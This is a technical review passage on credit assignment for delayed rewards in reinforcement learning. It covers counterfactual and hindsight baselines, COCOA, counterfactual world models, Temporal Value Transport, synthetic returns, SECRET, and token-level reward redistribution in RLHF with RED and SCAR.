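The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, from the actual return. Before the match Alice knew nothing about Megan, so she would have put the chance of winning at 50%, and with that baseline the win would still count as a success for her. Afterwards she knows that Megan is a strong player and that the team was likely to win anyway. If the baseline includes this knowledge, Alice gets almost no credit for the win.

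Baselines normally use only what the agent knew before it acted. The reason is clear from the proof that a baseline $b$ adds no bias:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]
&=\mathbb{E}[b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}[b]\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\\
&=\mathbb{E}[b]\;\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=0.
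\end{aligned}
$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Only the first line restricts $b$. It replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages, which is valid if $b$ and the action are independent in the given state. Information from the past always meets this condition. Information from the future, written $\Phi$, also meets it as long as $\Phi$ is independent of the action in that state. The baseline can then be $V(s,\Phi)$, the expected return given the state and $\Phi$. Mesnard and colleagues, who introduced this notation, prove that the resulting advantage estimates vary no more than those from the ordinary baseline $V(s)$.

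Suppose an agent takes a key worth 1 point in half of its episodes, and a coin toss then adds 10 points or nothing whether or not it took the key. The ordinary baseline is the average return, 5.5, so taking the key gets a credit of 5.5 after a lucky toss and −4.5 after an unlucky one. These average to the correct value of 0.5, but estimating that average accurately takes many episodes. If the baseline includes the result of the toss, it is 10.5 after a lucky toss and 0.5 after an unlucky one, and taking the key gets a credit of exactly 0.5 every time.

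If the baseline includes whether the agent took the key, it equals the action's own value, $Q(s,a)$, and the credit for each action averages zero. The agent would attribute every outcome to luck and learn nothing, which the paper compares to learned helplessness. If the baseline includes only part of this information, the action loses only part of its credit.

The agent can correct for a leak by multiplying the baseline by $\pi(a\mid s)/P(a\mid s,\Phi)$, as long as this ratio is always finite. The return form of hindsight credit assignment is the special case where $\Phi$ is the return itself. The correction adds variance, so Mesnard and colleagues try to remove the leak instead.

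They train a network to read the whole episode and produce $\Phi$. One part of its training makes $\Phi$ useful for predicting the return. Another penalizes it if a separate classifier can use $\Phi$ to improve its prediction of the action. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$L_{\text{ind}}=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log \hat P(a\mid s,\Phi)\big].$$

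The penalty is zero only when the classifier's probabilities $\hat P$ match the policy's. But a weak classifier may miss a dependence, so a penalty of zero guarantees independence only if the classifier is accurate.

In the first test, the agent saw a number from −10 to 10 and scored best by choosing the same number, while random noise affected its reward. As the noise grew, the standard policy gradient performed much worse, while the new method's performance hardly changed. With almost no noise, however, the new method did worse than the standard one. Some information about the action had leaked into $\Phi$, so the agent attributed to chance rewards that its own actions had caused. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse.

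### The key-to-door results

The main test was a grid world with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, for no immediate reward, and collect ten apples in the second. In the third, it earns 1 point for opening a door if it has the key. In the high-variance version, each episode randomly sets the value of every apple to either 1 point or 10. Collecting them all therefore earns 10 or 100 points, and this variation makes the single point for the door hard to detect.

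An actor-critic method, a policy gradient with a learned value function as its baseline, needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. Counterfactual credit assignment learned to open it quickly and consistently over ten runs and outperformed both forms of hindsight credit assignment. The value of the apples is an ideal case for a future-dependent baseline because it strongly affects the return but doesn't depend on the agent's decision about the key.

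When every apple was worth 1 point, actor-critic and the new method both solved the task perfectly. Both forms of hindsight credit assignment had trouble with the door and even with the apples. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that those methods depend too heavily on their learned classifiers and are not guaranteed to have lower variance.

### When the state records the action

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, found a more basic problem, which remains even if the hindsight probabilities are exact. In the earlier example, the agent takes the key to the house with probability 0.25. It might also win 10 points on the way, in a lottery that has nothing to do with the key. But the state at that moment includes whether the agent is carrying the key, so in hindsight the probability that it took the key is either 1 or 0.

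If the agent has the key, the ratio for taking it is $1/0.25=4$, and the lottery win adds $10\times(4-1)=30$ points to the estimated advantage of taking the key. If it doesn't have the key, the ratio is 0 and the win subtracts 10. The average is $0.25\times30-0.75\times10=0$, which is correct, but estimates from single episodes are noisy.

In the extreme case, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so any later state reveals all the earlier actions. The term that credits the choice at step $t$ for a later reward $r_k$ then becomes

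$$
\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s_t)\Big(\frac{\mathbf 1[a=a_t]}{\pi(a\mid s_t)}-1\Big)r_k
=\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\,r_k
=r_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),
$$

where $\mathbf 1[a=a_t]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. The −1 disappears because the gradients of the probabilities add up to zero. What is left is the REINFORCE term, so the agent has gained nothing from training a classifier.

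Many environments come close to this extreme. In a game with detailed images, almost any action changes the later frames a little. The agent needs detailed states to choose well, but the same detail makes its past actions look responsible for everything that followed. RUDDER's explaining-away problem comes from the same kind of state, but there the earlier action gets too little credit.

COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), the method that Meulemans and colleagues propose, conditions on the reward instead of the state. Let $u$ describe a rewarding outcome, for instance by its number of points. The contribution coefficient is

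$$w(s,a,u)=\frac{\sum_{k\ge1}P_\pi(u_{t+k}=u\mid s,a)}{\sum_{k\ge1}P_\pi(u_{t+k}=u\mid s)}-1=\frac{P_\pi(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1.$$

The sums add up the chances of the outcome over all later steps, so $w$ is the proportional change in the expected number of times it occurs. A value of 1 means the action doubles that number, and 0 means it makes no difference. In the example, 25% of the lottery winners have the key, as do 25% of all agents, so the coefficient for the lottery is 0. For getting into the house, the coefficient is 1 if the agent takes the key and −1/3 if it leaves the key.

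The gradient estimate weights every later reward by its coefficient:

$$\sum_t\Big[r_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s_t)\sum_{k\ge1}w(s_t,a,u_{t+k})\,r_{t+k}\Big].$$

The estimator is unbiased if the coefficients are exact and $u$ contains everything needed to predict the reward. Many choices of $u$ qualify, including the full state, which essentially gives back the original method. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the variance is lowest when $u$ is the reward itself and rises as $u$ includes more information about earlier actions, up to the variance of REINFORCE. The proof covers only tasks with a single reward at the end and a single choice to learn, but measurements on randomly generated trees of states showed the same pattern for longer tasks.

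### Testing the coefficients

For their main experiment, Meulemans and colleagues simplified the key-to-door task to a straight track with 100 steps between the key and the door and apples of varying value in between. The track is simple enough that they could calculate the exact coefficients and gradient, which let them assess each formula separately from its learned model.

COCOA with exact quantities solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a policy gradient with perfect action values. Both forms of hindsight credit assignment did little better than REINFORCE and never learned to pick up the key reliably. The state form failed because the state includes whether the agent has the key. The return form is biased in this task and in many others, even with exact probabilities.

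With learned coefficients, COCOA still needed fewer episodes than every other method over 30 runs. It also learned faster than a method that used learned action values, which have to predict the total from all the apples as well as the treasure. COCOA only has to learn that the key doesn't affect the apples. As the distance between key and door increased, the other methods got worse and COCOA hardly changed. Its gradient estimates were also more accurate than those of the alternatives when the coefficients were significantly biased, so in this task the reduction in noise outweighed the bias.

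When $u$ was the number of points and some apples were worth as much as the treasure, the classifier couldn't distinguish the two, and performance dropped. A second version, which learns features of whatever object gave the reward, still did well.

The collapse can also recur if every state has its own reward value, as may happen when rewards are continuous, because the reward then identifies the state. Meulemans and colleagues suggest treating such rewards as noisy, so that several states could have produced the same value. This lowers the variance but adds bias. The classifier also has to learn from rewards the current policy has obtained, so it has little training data in tasks where rewards are rare, which is where credit assignment matters most.

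### Replaying the episode with other actions

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) estimates the luck in an episode by replaying it. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A counterfactual world model also receives what really happened and predicts what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same circumstances. For example, in a game where a dinosaur must avoid obstacles, the model keeps the obstacles from the real episode and changes only the dinosaur's movements.

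Their method takes one real episode and generates $m-1$ alternatives to it, usually three. Each episode's baseline is the average return of the others:

$$b^{(j)}=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l\ne j}G^{(l)}.$$

If a coin toss adds 10 points to the real episode, it also adds 10 to every alternative, so it cancels out when they are compared. An ordinary world model would sample a new toss for each alternative.

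Kim and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate is unbiased if the alternatives are exact. Any causal model with the right transition probabilities gives the right average, even if it doesn't reproduce the true causes of events, though the variance may differ. They also show that with an imperfect model, the bias at each state where alternatives begin is at most $z_{\max}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is the average error in the model's expected returns and $z_{\max}$ is the largest possible length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$.

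They compared the methods on a version of the number-matching problem in which the noise shifts the agent's choice. The table gives the variance of the gradient estimate and the size of its bias relative to the true gradient, for an agent that chooses at random:

| Method | Variance, noise 30 | Bias, noise 30 | Variance, noise 60 | Bias, noise 60 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| REINFORCE with a learned baseline | 20,995 | 0 | 301,304 | 0 |
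| Counterfactual credit assignment | 8,465 | 2.20 | 121,238 | 8.70 |
| Ordinary world model | 18,539 | 0.52 | 265,281 | 1.79 |
| Counterfactual world model | 1,551 | 0.001 | 5,987 | 0.003 |

A bias of 2.20 means the estimate is off, on average, by more than twice the length of the true gradient. The figures for counterfactual credit assignment come from a competing team's reimplementation. Despite the bias, the method learned better policies than REINFORCE when noise was high. Still, the figures show how far a learned method can be from the guarantee that holds in the exact case.

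The counterfactual model had an advantage in this test because it trained on pairs of outcomes with identical noise, which usually only a simulator can provide. For the dinosaur game, the team trained an ordinary image-generating world model on recorded play and adapted it to produce alternative outcomes. The adapted model finds the random input that would have made it generate the real next frame, then reuses that input with a different action.

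This allows the kind of leak that Mesnard and colleagues tried to prevent. A classifier could recover the real action from the reconstructed random input 98% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. But the alternatives themselves showed no sign of a leak. A classifier given the alternatives identified the real action 53% of the time, compared with 55% for one given only the scene and the new action.

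Over 15 training runs, agents that used the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents that used the ordinary world model. PPO, which uses no world model, hit 3.3%. Training with the counterfactual model took about ten times as long as training in the real game.

PPO, a well-established general method, was also a strong competitor on a 43-step version of the key-to-door track, a task built to need special credit assignment. After about 2 million steps, PPO collected the treasure 98.1% of the time and the counterfactual model 98.2%, while COCOA's results varied much more between its five runs. The gap was wider in another test, where the agent switches between several problems and sees the result of a choice only when it returns to that problem. The counterfactual model succeeded 99.99% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary world model and 82% when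 the agent used independent real episodes as its baseline. Both models had trained beforehand on data from a separately trained policy, which probably gave them an advantage over methods without a model.

Sharing the same luck can also be harmful, as Kim and colleagues show with a choice between two actions where chance decides which one is better. Every alternative repeats the same accident, so the agent learns which action was better that time, not which is better in general. The variance of the gradient was 3.45 times as high as with independent episodes. When they added enough luck that affected both actions equally, the variance fell to 0.35 times that of independent episodes.

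## The view that memory can carry value back across long delays

Hindsight methods must learn a model of how outcomes depend on actions, but an agent with a memory may already produce part of that information as it acts. For example, to predict whether a door will open, the agent has to look up whether it picked up the key, so the memory it retrieves points to the step that mattered. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm called Temporal Value Transport (TVT), and compares it to the way people dwell on past decisions and act differently next time.

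### Why unrelated rewards get in the way

Most of their tasks have the same three phases as the key-to-door task, which they introduced. In these tasks, the agent sees first-person images of a 3D world. The first phase lasts five seconds, and the second, the apple phase, lasts 30. In the last phase the agent can earn 10 points, but only if it did something useful in the first phase, such as picking up the key.

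The apples are worth 5 points each, and a room holds 36 of them on average. An agent that collects them all earns about 180 points, with a variance of 630, so luck typically moves its score by 25 points. Hung and colleagues show that the ratio of signal to noise in the policy gradient for the first phase is approximately

$$\text{SNR}\approx\frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta]\rVert^2}{C\,\mathrm{Var}[\text{apple rewards}]+\mathrm{Var}[\Delta\theta\mid\text{no apples}]},$$

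where $\Delta\theta$ is the update to the policy and $C$ doesn't depend on the rewards. Once the apples dominate the noise, doubling their variance halves the ratio, and the agent needs twice as many episodes per update to make up for it.

A low discount factor would remove both this noise and the signal. The apple phase lasts 450 steps at 15 steps per second, so with $\gamma=0.96$, a reward after the phase counts for about a hundred-millionth of its size at the steps before it. TVT keeps the low discount factor and uses a separate mechanism to credit late rewards to the steps that led to them.

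### How value travels to a remembered step

At every step, the agent compresses what it observes into a list of numbers and stores the list in a new memory slot. It learns how to do this by trying to reconstruct the image, its last action and its last reward, and by predicting future reward. Without the reconstruction, the agent did worse even at a simpler task that only required it to remember a colour.

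Three readers search the memory at each step. Each compares a search key with the stored summaries and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. It also outputs a read strength, which sharpens the weights. The agent learns what to search for because good retrievals improve its actions and value predictions.

When a reader's strength rises above a threshold, TVT finds the step $t'$ at which it peaks. If $w_{t'}[t]$ is the weight on the memory from step $t$, and $\hat V_{t'+1}$ is the value the agent predicts just after the retrieval, the reward for step $t$ becomes

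$$r_t\;\leftarrow\;r_t+0.9\,w_{t'}[t]\,\hat V_{t'+1}.$$

The algorithm uses the prediction from step $t'+1$ because it is the first one based on the retrieved memory. It sends no value back to the most recent 25 steps, which ordinary learning can already reach. A small penalty on high read strengths discourages needless retrievals.

Suppose the agent stands at the door, retrieves the memory of taking the key and predicts a value of 8. If 60% of the weight is on the step where it took the key, that step gets a bonus of $0.9\times0.6\times8=4.32$. An ordinary algorithm then treats the bonus as if it were reward from the environment.

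At the door, the agent needs to remember the key only to predict its reward, because walking forward is the best move whether or not it has the key. Early in training, it picks up the key by accident in a few episodes and learns to recall this at the door. TVT uses that recall to reward the pickup.

### Results across the apple phase

In the Key-to-Door task, TVT learned to take the key, while no comparison agent did so reliably. Its estimates of the return in the first phase had nearly a hundred times less variance than the undiscounted return. When the apple rewards varied little, even a plain LSTM agent with no external memory and no discounting could solve the task, but its performance fell as their variance rose from 25 to 361. This supports the paper's claim that the main difficulty is noise rather than the delay itself.

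Another task, Active Visual Match, requires the agent to find a coloured square in a two-room maze and later choose the same colour from four. The right choice earns 10 points and a wrong one 1, so guessing earns 3.25 on average. The memory agent without TVT scored about 4.5, because it sometimes saw the square by chance. With TVT, the agent learned to search for the square, and learned faster than the agent without TVT did even when the apples were worth nothing. It also learned with a 60-second apple phase.

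TVT can also carry value back in stages. In a five-phase version of the task, the agent must take a key, use it to open a door and see a coloured square, and then match the colour, with 15 seconds of collecting apples between each step. Recalling the square at the end raises the value of opening the door, and recalling the key at the door passes part of that value back to the first phase. TVT solved this task reliably, while the other agents matched the colour only at chance level.

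The method also works when every possible reward is negative. In one task, a red key leads to a reward of −1, a blue key to −10 and no key to −20. The agent learned to take the red key.

All these results come from five runs per agent, on tasks built so that recalling the right moment identifies the cause of the reward. Hung and colleagues also tested three tasks designed for ordinary discounted learning. TVT matched the plain memory agent on one, finished slightly lower on another, and learned more slowly and finished lower on the third. Hung and colleagues explain that unnecessary retrievals can assign value to steps that did not contribute to the reward.

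### Predicting a late reward from earlier states

TVT sends back the whole value predicted at the moment of recall. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) object that this can't separate out how much each of several steps contributed to one reward. If an agent catches 7 balls out of 20 and receives 7 points at the end, each catch should get one point of credit. They add that TVT has to process the remembered step and the moment of recall in the same stretch of training data, which is hard when episodes are very long.

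Their alternative predicts each reward as a sum of contributions from the states before it. Three small networks, which learn by reducing the squared error, produce the prediction

$$\hat r_t=b(s_t)+g(s_t)\,\big[c(s_0)+c(s_1)+\dots+c(s_{t-1})\big].$$

Here $b(s_t)$ is the part of the reward that the current state explains by itself, and $c(s_k)$ is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate $g(s_t)$, a number between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier states matter for the reward at this step. In Key-to-Door, the gate should be close to 1 at the door, and $c$ should be large for the state where the agent picks up the key.

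The function $c$ takes only the earlier state as input, so the agent can calculate a state's contribution as soon as it gets there, long before the reward arrives. Raposo and colleagues call this the synthetic return and train the agent on

$$\tilde r_t=\alpha\,c(s_t)+\beta\,r_t ,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the synthetic and the original reward.

With a single reward at the end, this method is close to regression on episode totals, and neither determines how to split credit between states that always occur together. One difference is that, because of the baseline $b$, $c$ measures how much better or worse than usual the later reward will be. In a version of Key-to-Door where opening the door earned nothing but stopped a penalty of 1 point per step, the key still had a clearly positive synthetic return.

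The team added synthetic returns to IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that learns from many copies of a game at once. In the ball-catching game with all rewards delayed to the end, the combined agent learned to catch all 20 balls after 60 million steps, whereas IMPALA alone averaged 13 catches after 200 million steps. The synthetic return rose at each catch and dipped slightly at each miss. In Pong, which doesn't require long-range credit assignment, adding synthetic returns made no difference.

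### The skiing result

Skiing was one of the last Atari games that learning agents mastered. The player must ski through a series of gates but finds out only at the end how many it missed. Agent57, which held the previous record, needed 43.5 billion steps in its best run to reach human performance. IMPALA with synthetic returns did so in under 1.5 billion, while IMPALA alone failed to learn.

These figures describe the method at its best, because the published curves show the top four of 40 runs, which differed in their random seeds and in settings such as the learning rate. Forty full runs of 1.5 billion steps each would total 60 billion steps, although the team stopped the less promising runs early. Raposo and colleagues report large differences between seeds even within narrow ranges of settings. The result therefore shows that a simple agent can solve Skiing quickly with this signal,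 but not that a typical run will do so.

The best setting for Skiing was $\beta=0$, so the agent learned only from synthetic returns, not from the game's own reward. Its high scores are good evidence that the learned contributions tracked the real score in those runs. In runs where the contributions were wrong, the agent had no other signal to correct it.

### Reading credit from attention weights

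*Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, Marinier and colleagues, 2019) introduces SECRET, a method that assigns credit using a separate network that never controls the agent. The network is a transformer trained on recorded episodes to predict whether the reward at each step is positive, negative or zero. It predicts only the sign because networks trained to predict the amount tended to settle on poor solutions.

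For each prediction, the transformer assigns attention weights to the current step and the steps before it. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the network takes from each step. SECRET treats them as shares of credit. If $w_{t\leftarrow i}$ is the attention on step $t$ when the network predicts the reward at step $i$, then step $t$ receives

$$\sum_{i\ge t}w_{t\leftarrow i}\,r_i .$$

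A network that receives the full current state has little need to use earlier states. RUDDER has this problem when the last state alone is enough to predict the return. SECRET therefore hides part of the state from its network. In grid worlds, for example, the network receives only the 3×3 area around the agent.

The method uses these shares as the potential in potential-based shaping rather than giving them to the agent directly as rewards. A state's potential is the credit of the actions that led to it, averaged over a set of sampled episodes. Suppose an agent must press two switches before collecting a prize worth 1, and the network divides its attention equally between the two presses, so each press gets a credit of 0.5. If 10% of the sampled episodes pass through the state just after the second press and go on to win the prize, that state's potential is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$.

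An ordinary move gets little attention, so the next state usually has a lower potential and the agent loses most of the bonus one step later. The bonus mainly draws the agent to the switches early in training, before its value estimates reflect that loss.

Ferret and colleagues tested how accurately the method assigned credit on grids where they knew which moves had pressed a switch. They counted any attention weight above 0.2 as credit. By that measure, 96% of the credited moves were correct, and the method found 94% of the moves that deserved credit. Agents with the shaped reward learned faster on new grids of the same kind, on larger grids and on grids with reversed controls. With reversed controls, reusing a trained agent's weights could slow learning, but reusing its credit assignments did not.

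PPO agents also learned faster in a 3D puzzle with keys and doors. The predictor for this puzzle needed 10,000 episodes from an agent that had already learned the task, because random play almost never succeeded. SECRET can therefore transfer knowledge about which steps matter, but only once successful episodes are available. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies attention-based redistribution to language models.

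### Which of these methods keep the original objective

SECRET changes the reward only through potential-based shaping, so it preserves the optimal policies even if its attention falls on the wrong steps. This guarantee requires a potential that depends on the true state. In the 3D puzzle, the agent couldn't observe the full state, so SECRET used a hand-built state consisting of the agent's position and the key it was carrying.

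TVT has no such guarantee, since it adds value to earlier steps without subtracting it elsewhere. Each of the three readers can send value back separately, so the total bonus may be larger than the reward that prompted it. A step can also earn a bonus just because the agent recalls it. Suppose the last phase is worth 5 points whatever the agent did earlier, but the agent strongly recalls action A and never recalls action B. A earns a bonus of up to 4.5 per reader and B earns nothing, although both are equally good.

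Synthetic returns can count the same reward twice. Suppose an agent can either take a key that leads to 5 points much later or earn 7 points immediately. If the key has a synthetic return of 5, $\alpha=\beta=1$ and there is no discounting, taking the key earns 5 now and 5 later, so the worse choice looks better. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge the double counting and reply that a low discount factor makes the late reward negligible. The agent in this example would then correctly prefer 7 to 5, but the key's value would depend almost entirely on the size of the synthetic return. With $\alpha=0.5$, the key would be worth 2.5, and the agent would wrongly prefer an immediate reward of 3.

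The size of $c$ isn't fixed either. A gate of 1 with a contribution of 5 gives the same predicted reward as a gate of 0.5 with a contribution of 10. Raposo and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees sensible values, but found that the method worked well in practice and that the learned contributions made sense. Hung and colleagues likewise call TVT "a heuristic algorithm but one that expresses coherent principles" and defend it by its performance. These are reasonable defences of a learning aid, but they cover only the tasks tested, and in most of those the researchers already knew which step mattered.

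A memory-based bonus can come with a guarantee that it won't change the best policy. *Contrastive Retrospection* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) stores successful and failed episodes and learns a small set of patterns that appear in the successes but not in the failures. The agent earns a bonus when its current state matches one of them. The team tried a plain bonus, which can change the best policy, and a potential-based version, which they state cannot. Both worked well in practice, so the guarantee seems to have sacrificed little performance here.

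Sun and colleagues also report that when success requires several steps that are far apart, earlier approaches to long-term credit are often not enough, even on simple tasks. In a 3D task that began with a choice between two objects, agents using synthetic returns had difficulty, while agents using Sun and colleagues' method came close to the maximum score. They argue that it is easier to look back from a success and find what all successes share than to predict the reward from every combination of steps. But their method needs a clear division of episodes into successes and failures, which many tasks don't provide.

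### Retrieval-weighted credit and RUDDER

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) proposes marking the few decisions that matter, storing them in memory and concentrating credit on them. The paper tests two quite different versions of this idea, but compares RUDDER only with the version that lacks similarity-based retrieval.

That comparison uses a watch-repair task. The agent sees one of four brands and decides whether to repair the watch, then waits 50 steps for the proceeds while random transport costs build up. Repairing pays off for only two of the brands. The method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action and uses a statistical test to find the parts the agent controls. It then stores the repair decision and averages the episode returns for each combination of brand and decision, ignoring the random parts of the state.

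Over 20 runs, the method needed an average of 1,532 episodes to make the right decision 95% of the time, while RUDDER needed 3,327, a statistically significant difference. The test correctly identified the controlled part of the state in every run.

The task suits the method unusually well, since it has one decision and a state with five clearly separated parts. Averaging the return after that decision is essentially Monte Carlo estimation, which the paper doesn't compare with the method. Fixed settings explain much of why 19 of the 20 runs finished between 1,196 and 1,221 episodes (the other took 7,757). The method has to try both choices at least 60 times for each brand, which takes at least 480 episodes, and Selvakumar measured accuracy over the last 750 episodes.

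The version that uses retrieval trains a language model to complete tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. It bookmarks every turn in which the model changes something in an app. At the end of the episode, it compares the text of the last observation with the text the apps returned at each bookmarked turn, and picks the six most similar turns. These share a total weight of 1, while every other turn gets 0.05. The method then rescales the weights and multiplies the episode's advantage by them, so on average a retrieved turn counts about three times as much as a turn that wasn't retrieved. If an episode has six or fewer bookmarked turns, all turns get the same weight, so the method has no effect.

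Selvakumar compared this version with LOOP, which gives every token in an episode the same advantage. At the last training step, the version with retrieval succeeded in 22 of 48 attempts (46%) and LOOP in 17 (35%), with one training run each. The gain came from tasks of medium difficulty. Retrieval did slightly worse on the easy tasks, and neither method solved any of the hardest. Selvakumar presents the result as a demonstration rather than a confirmation. A gap of five attempts could easily be chance, so it is still unclear whether similarity to the final observation is a good guide to credit.

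## Spreading a final score over the tokens and turns of a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, but its developers usually score only the finished text, so training on that score is a delayed-reward problem. The state is the prompt and the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the return is the final score. Appending a given token to a text always produces the same result, so the only randomness comes from the model's own choices, unless it is using tools or talking to someone. Researchers can also treat a longer stretch of text as one step, such as a phrase, a segment of reasoning or a turn in which the model uses a tool.

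In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network, the reward model. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(x,y')-r(x,y)}}.$$

Developers then train the language model to earn higher scores, usually with PPO and a small penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. In other tasks, a program can check the outcome, such as whether a maths answer is right.

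For outcomes that a program can check, the most popular algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several responses to the same prompt and gives every token of response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the response's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight answers are right, every token in a right answer gets 1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. A wrong answer may contain a page of correct reasoning before a single slip, but GRPO penalizes all of it equally.

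### Looking inside the reward model

An Atari game gives the agent a score and nothing else. Developers have the whole reward model, so they can examine its internal calculations or run it on any text they like. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the attention weights in its last layer as shares of credit. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token $t$, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1 over a response of $T$ tokens, the reward for that token is

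$$r_t=\beta\,\alpha_t\,r(x,y)+(1-\beta)\,\mathbf 1[t=T]\,r(x,y).$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how much of the score moves away from the last token. SECRET trained a separate network to get attention weights, but a reward model already produces them when it scores a response, so attention-based credit adds almost no computation. The paper argues that this is potential-based shaping and therefore doesn't change which policy is best, although its potential depends on the finished response, not just the text so far.

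In the first experiment, a small model (GPT-2) learned to write positive film reviews. With attention-based credit, it matched the best result of ordinary RLHF in fewer than half as many steps. Its average reward during training was 8.32, compared with 7.21 for a single reward at the end and 6.60 for an even split. In a dialogue task with a larger model, the even split did nearly as well as attention-based credit (6.44 compared with 6.55), while a single final reward averaged 5.78. When the film reviews had to be longer, up to 160 tokens, training on a single final reward often collapsed, but attention-based credit and the even split both stayed stable. This suggests that some of the benefit comes simply from spreading the reward.

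Attention weights can't be negative, so every token in a response with a positive score earns a positive reward, even in a clumsy phrase that lowered the score. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, avoid this by applying RUDDER's rule, with the reward model as a ready-made predictor. They compute a score after every token and reward the change:

$$r_t=r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{<t}).$$

One of their examples is the question "Was Walt Disney the original creator of Mickey Mouse?" Suppose the reward model gives 0.3 to the question alone, 0.7 once the response begins with "Yes", and 0.8 to the complete answer. "Yes" then receives 0.4, and the remaining words share 0.1. The total is 0.5 instead of 0.8 because it leaves out the 0.3 for the question. Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that it doesn't change the best policy, since it is the same for every response to a given prompt.

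On a question-answering dataset with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, PPO reached an average reward of 1.46 and PPO with RED reached 3.48. Attention-based credit reached only −0.43, so its success in the earlier paper doesn't carry over to every set-up. GPT-4 preferred RED's answers to the starting model's 59.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for PPO's answers. For summaries of Reddit posts, RED improved the reward only slightly with two of the three base models. In a third task, which combined rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, adding RED to one algorithm raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but also the harmfulness score from 0.85 to 2.05.

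Li and colleagues also added random errors to the token rewards, about as large as the normal variation between tokens, and corrected the total at the last token. The method still beat training on a single final reward. But random errors average out over many responses, whereas a reward model that consistently misjudges unfinished sentences would push the language model in the same direction every time.

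### Sharing the score among phrases

RED's credit depends on the order of the words. Suppose a reward model scores an empty film review 0, "not" 0, "bad" −2 and "not bad" 1. For the review "not bad", RED gives 0 to "not" and 1 to "bad", although "bad" on its own lowers the score.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. It considers every order in which the contributors could join and averages what each one adds. If the response consists of a set $N$ of $n$ units, such as words or phrases, the credit for unit $i$ is

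$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for the response with blanks in place of all the units outside $S$. In the example, "not" adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it joins "bad", which averages 1.5. "Bad" adds −2 or 1, which averages −0.5. All three methods divide up the same point in different ways:

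| Method | Credit for "not" | Credit for "bad" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attention-based credit, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| RED | 0 | 1 |
| SCAR | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Shapley values always add up to the score of the complete response. SCAR pays each unit's value at the unit's last token and mixes it with the original reward:

$$r_t=\alpha\,\phi_t+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf 1[t=T]\,r(x,y).$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the value of the unit that ends at token $t$, or zero if no unit ends there. The token rewards add up to $r(x,y)$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and Cao and colleagues use this to prove that the best policy doesn't change. They set $\alpha$ to 0.8 for film reviews and for following instructions, and to 1 for summaries.

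The main drawback is the amount of computation. An exact calculation would have to score every subset of the tokens, and a 50-token response has about $10^{15}$ subsets. Cao and colleagues therefore group tokens into phrases, or into sentences when responses are long, and use an approximation whose compute time grows only with the square of the number of units. In a comparison with one run each, phrases worked about as well as single tokens and needed 7 GPU-hours per 1,000 training steps instead of 48.

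Over five runs, SCAR achieved a higher average test reward than training with a single reward at the end: 9.27 versus 6.86 for film reviews, 4.35 versus 1.60 for summaries, and 7.31 versus 6.93 for instructions. Because SCAR optimizes the reward model's score, the judgements of other models are more informative. In comparisons with ordinary RLHF, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated SCAR's summaries better 61% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo rated its responses to instructions better 56% of the time.

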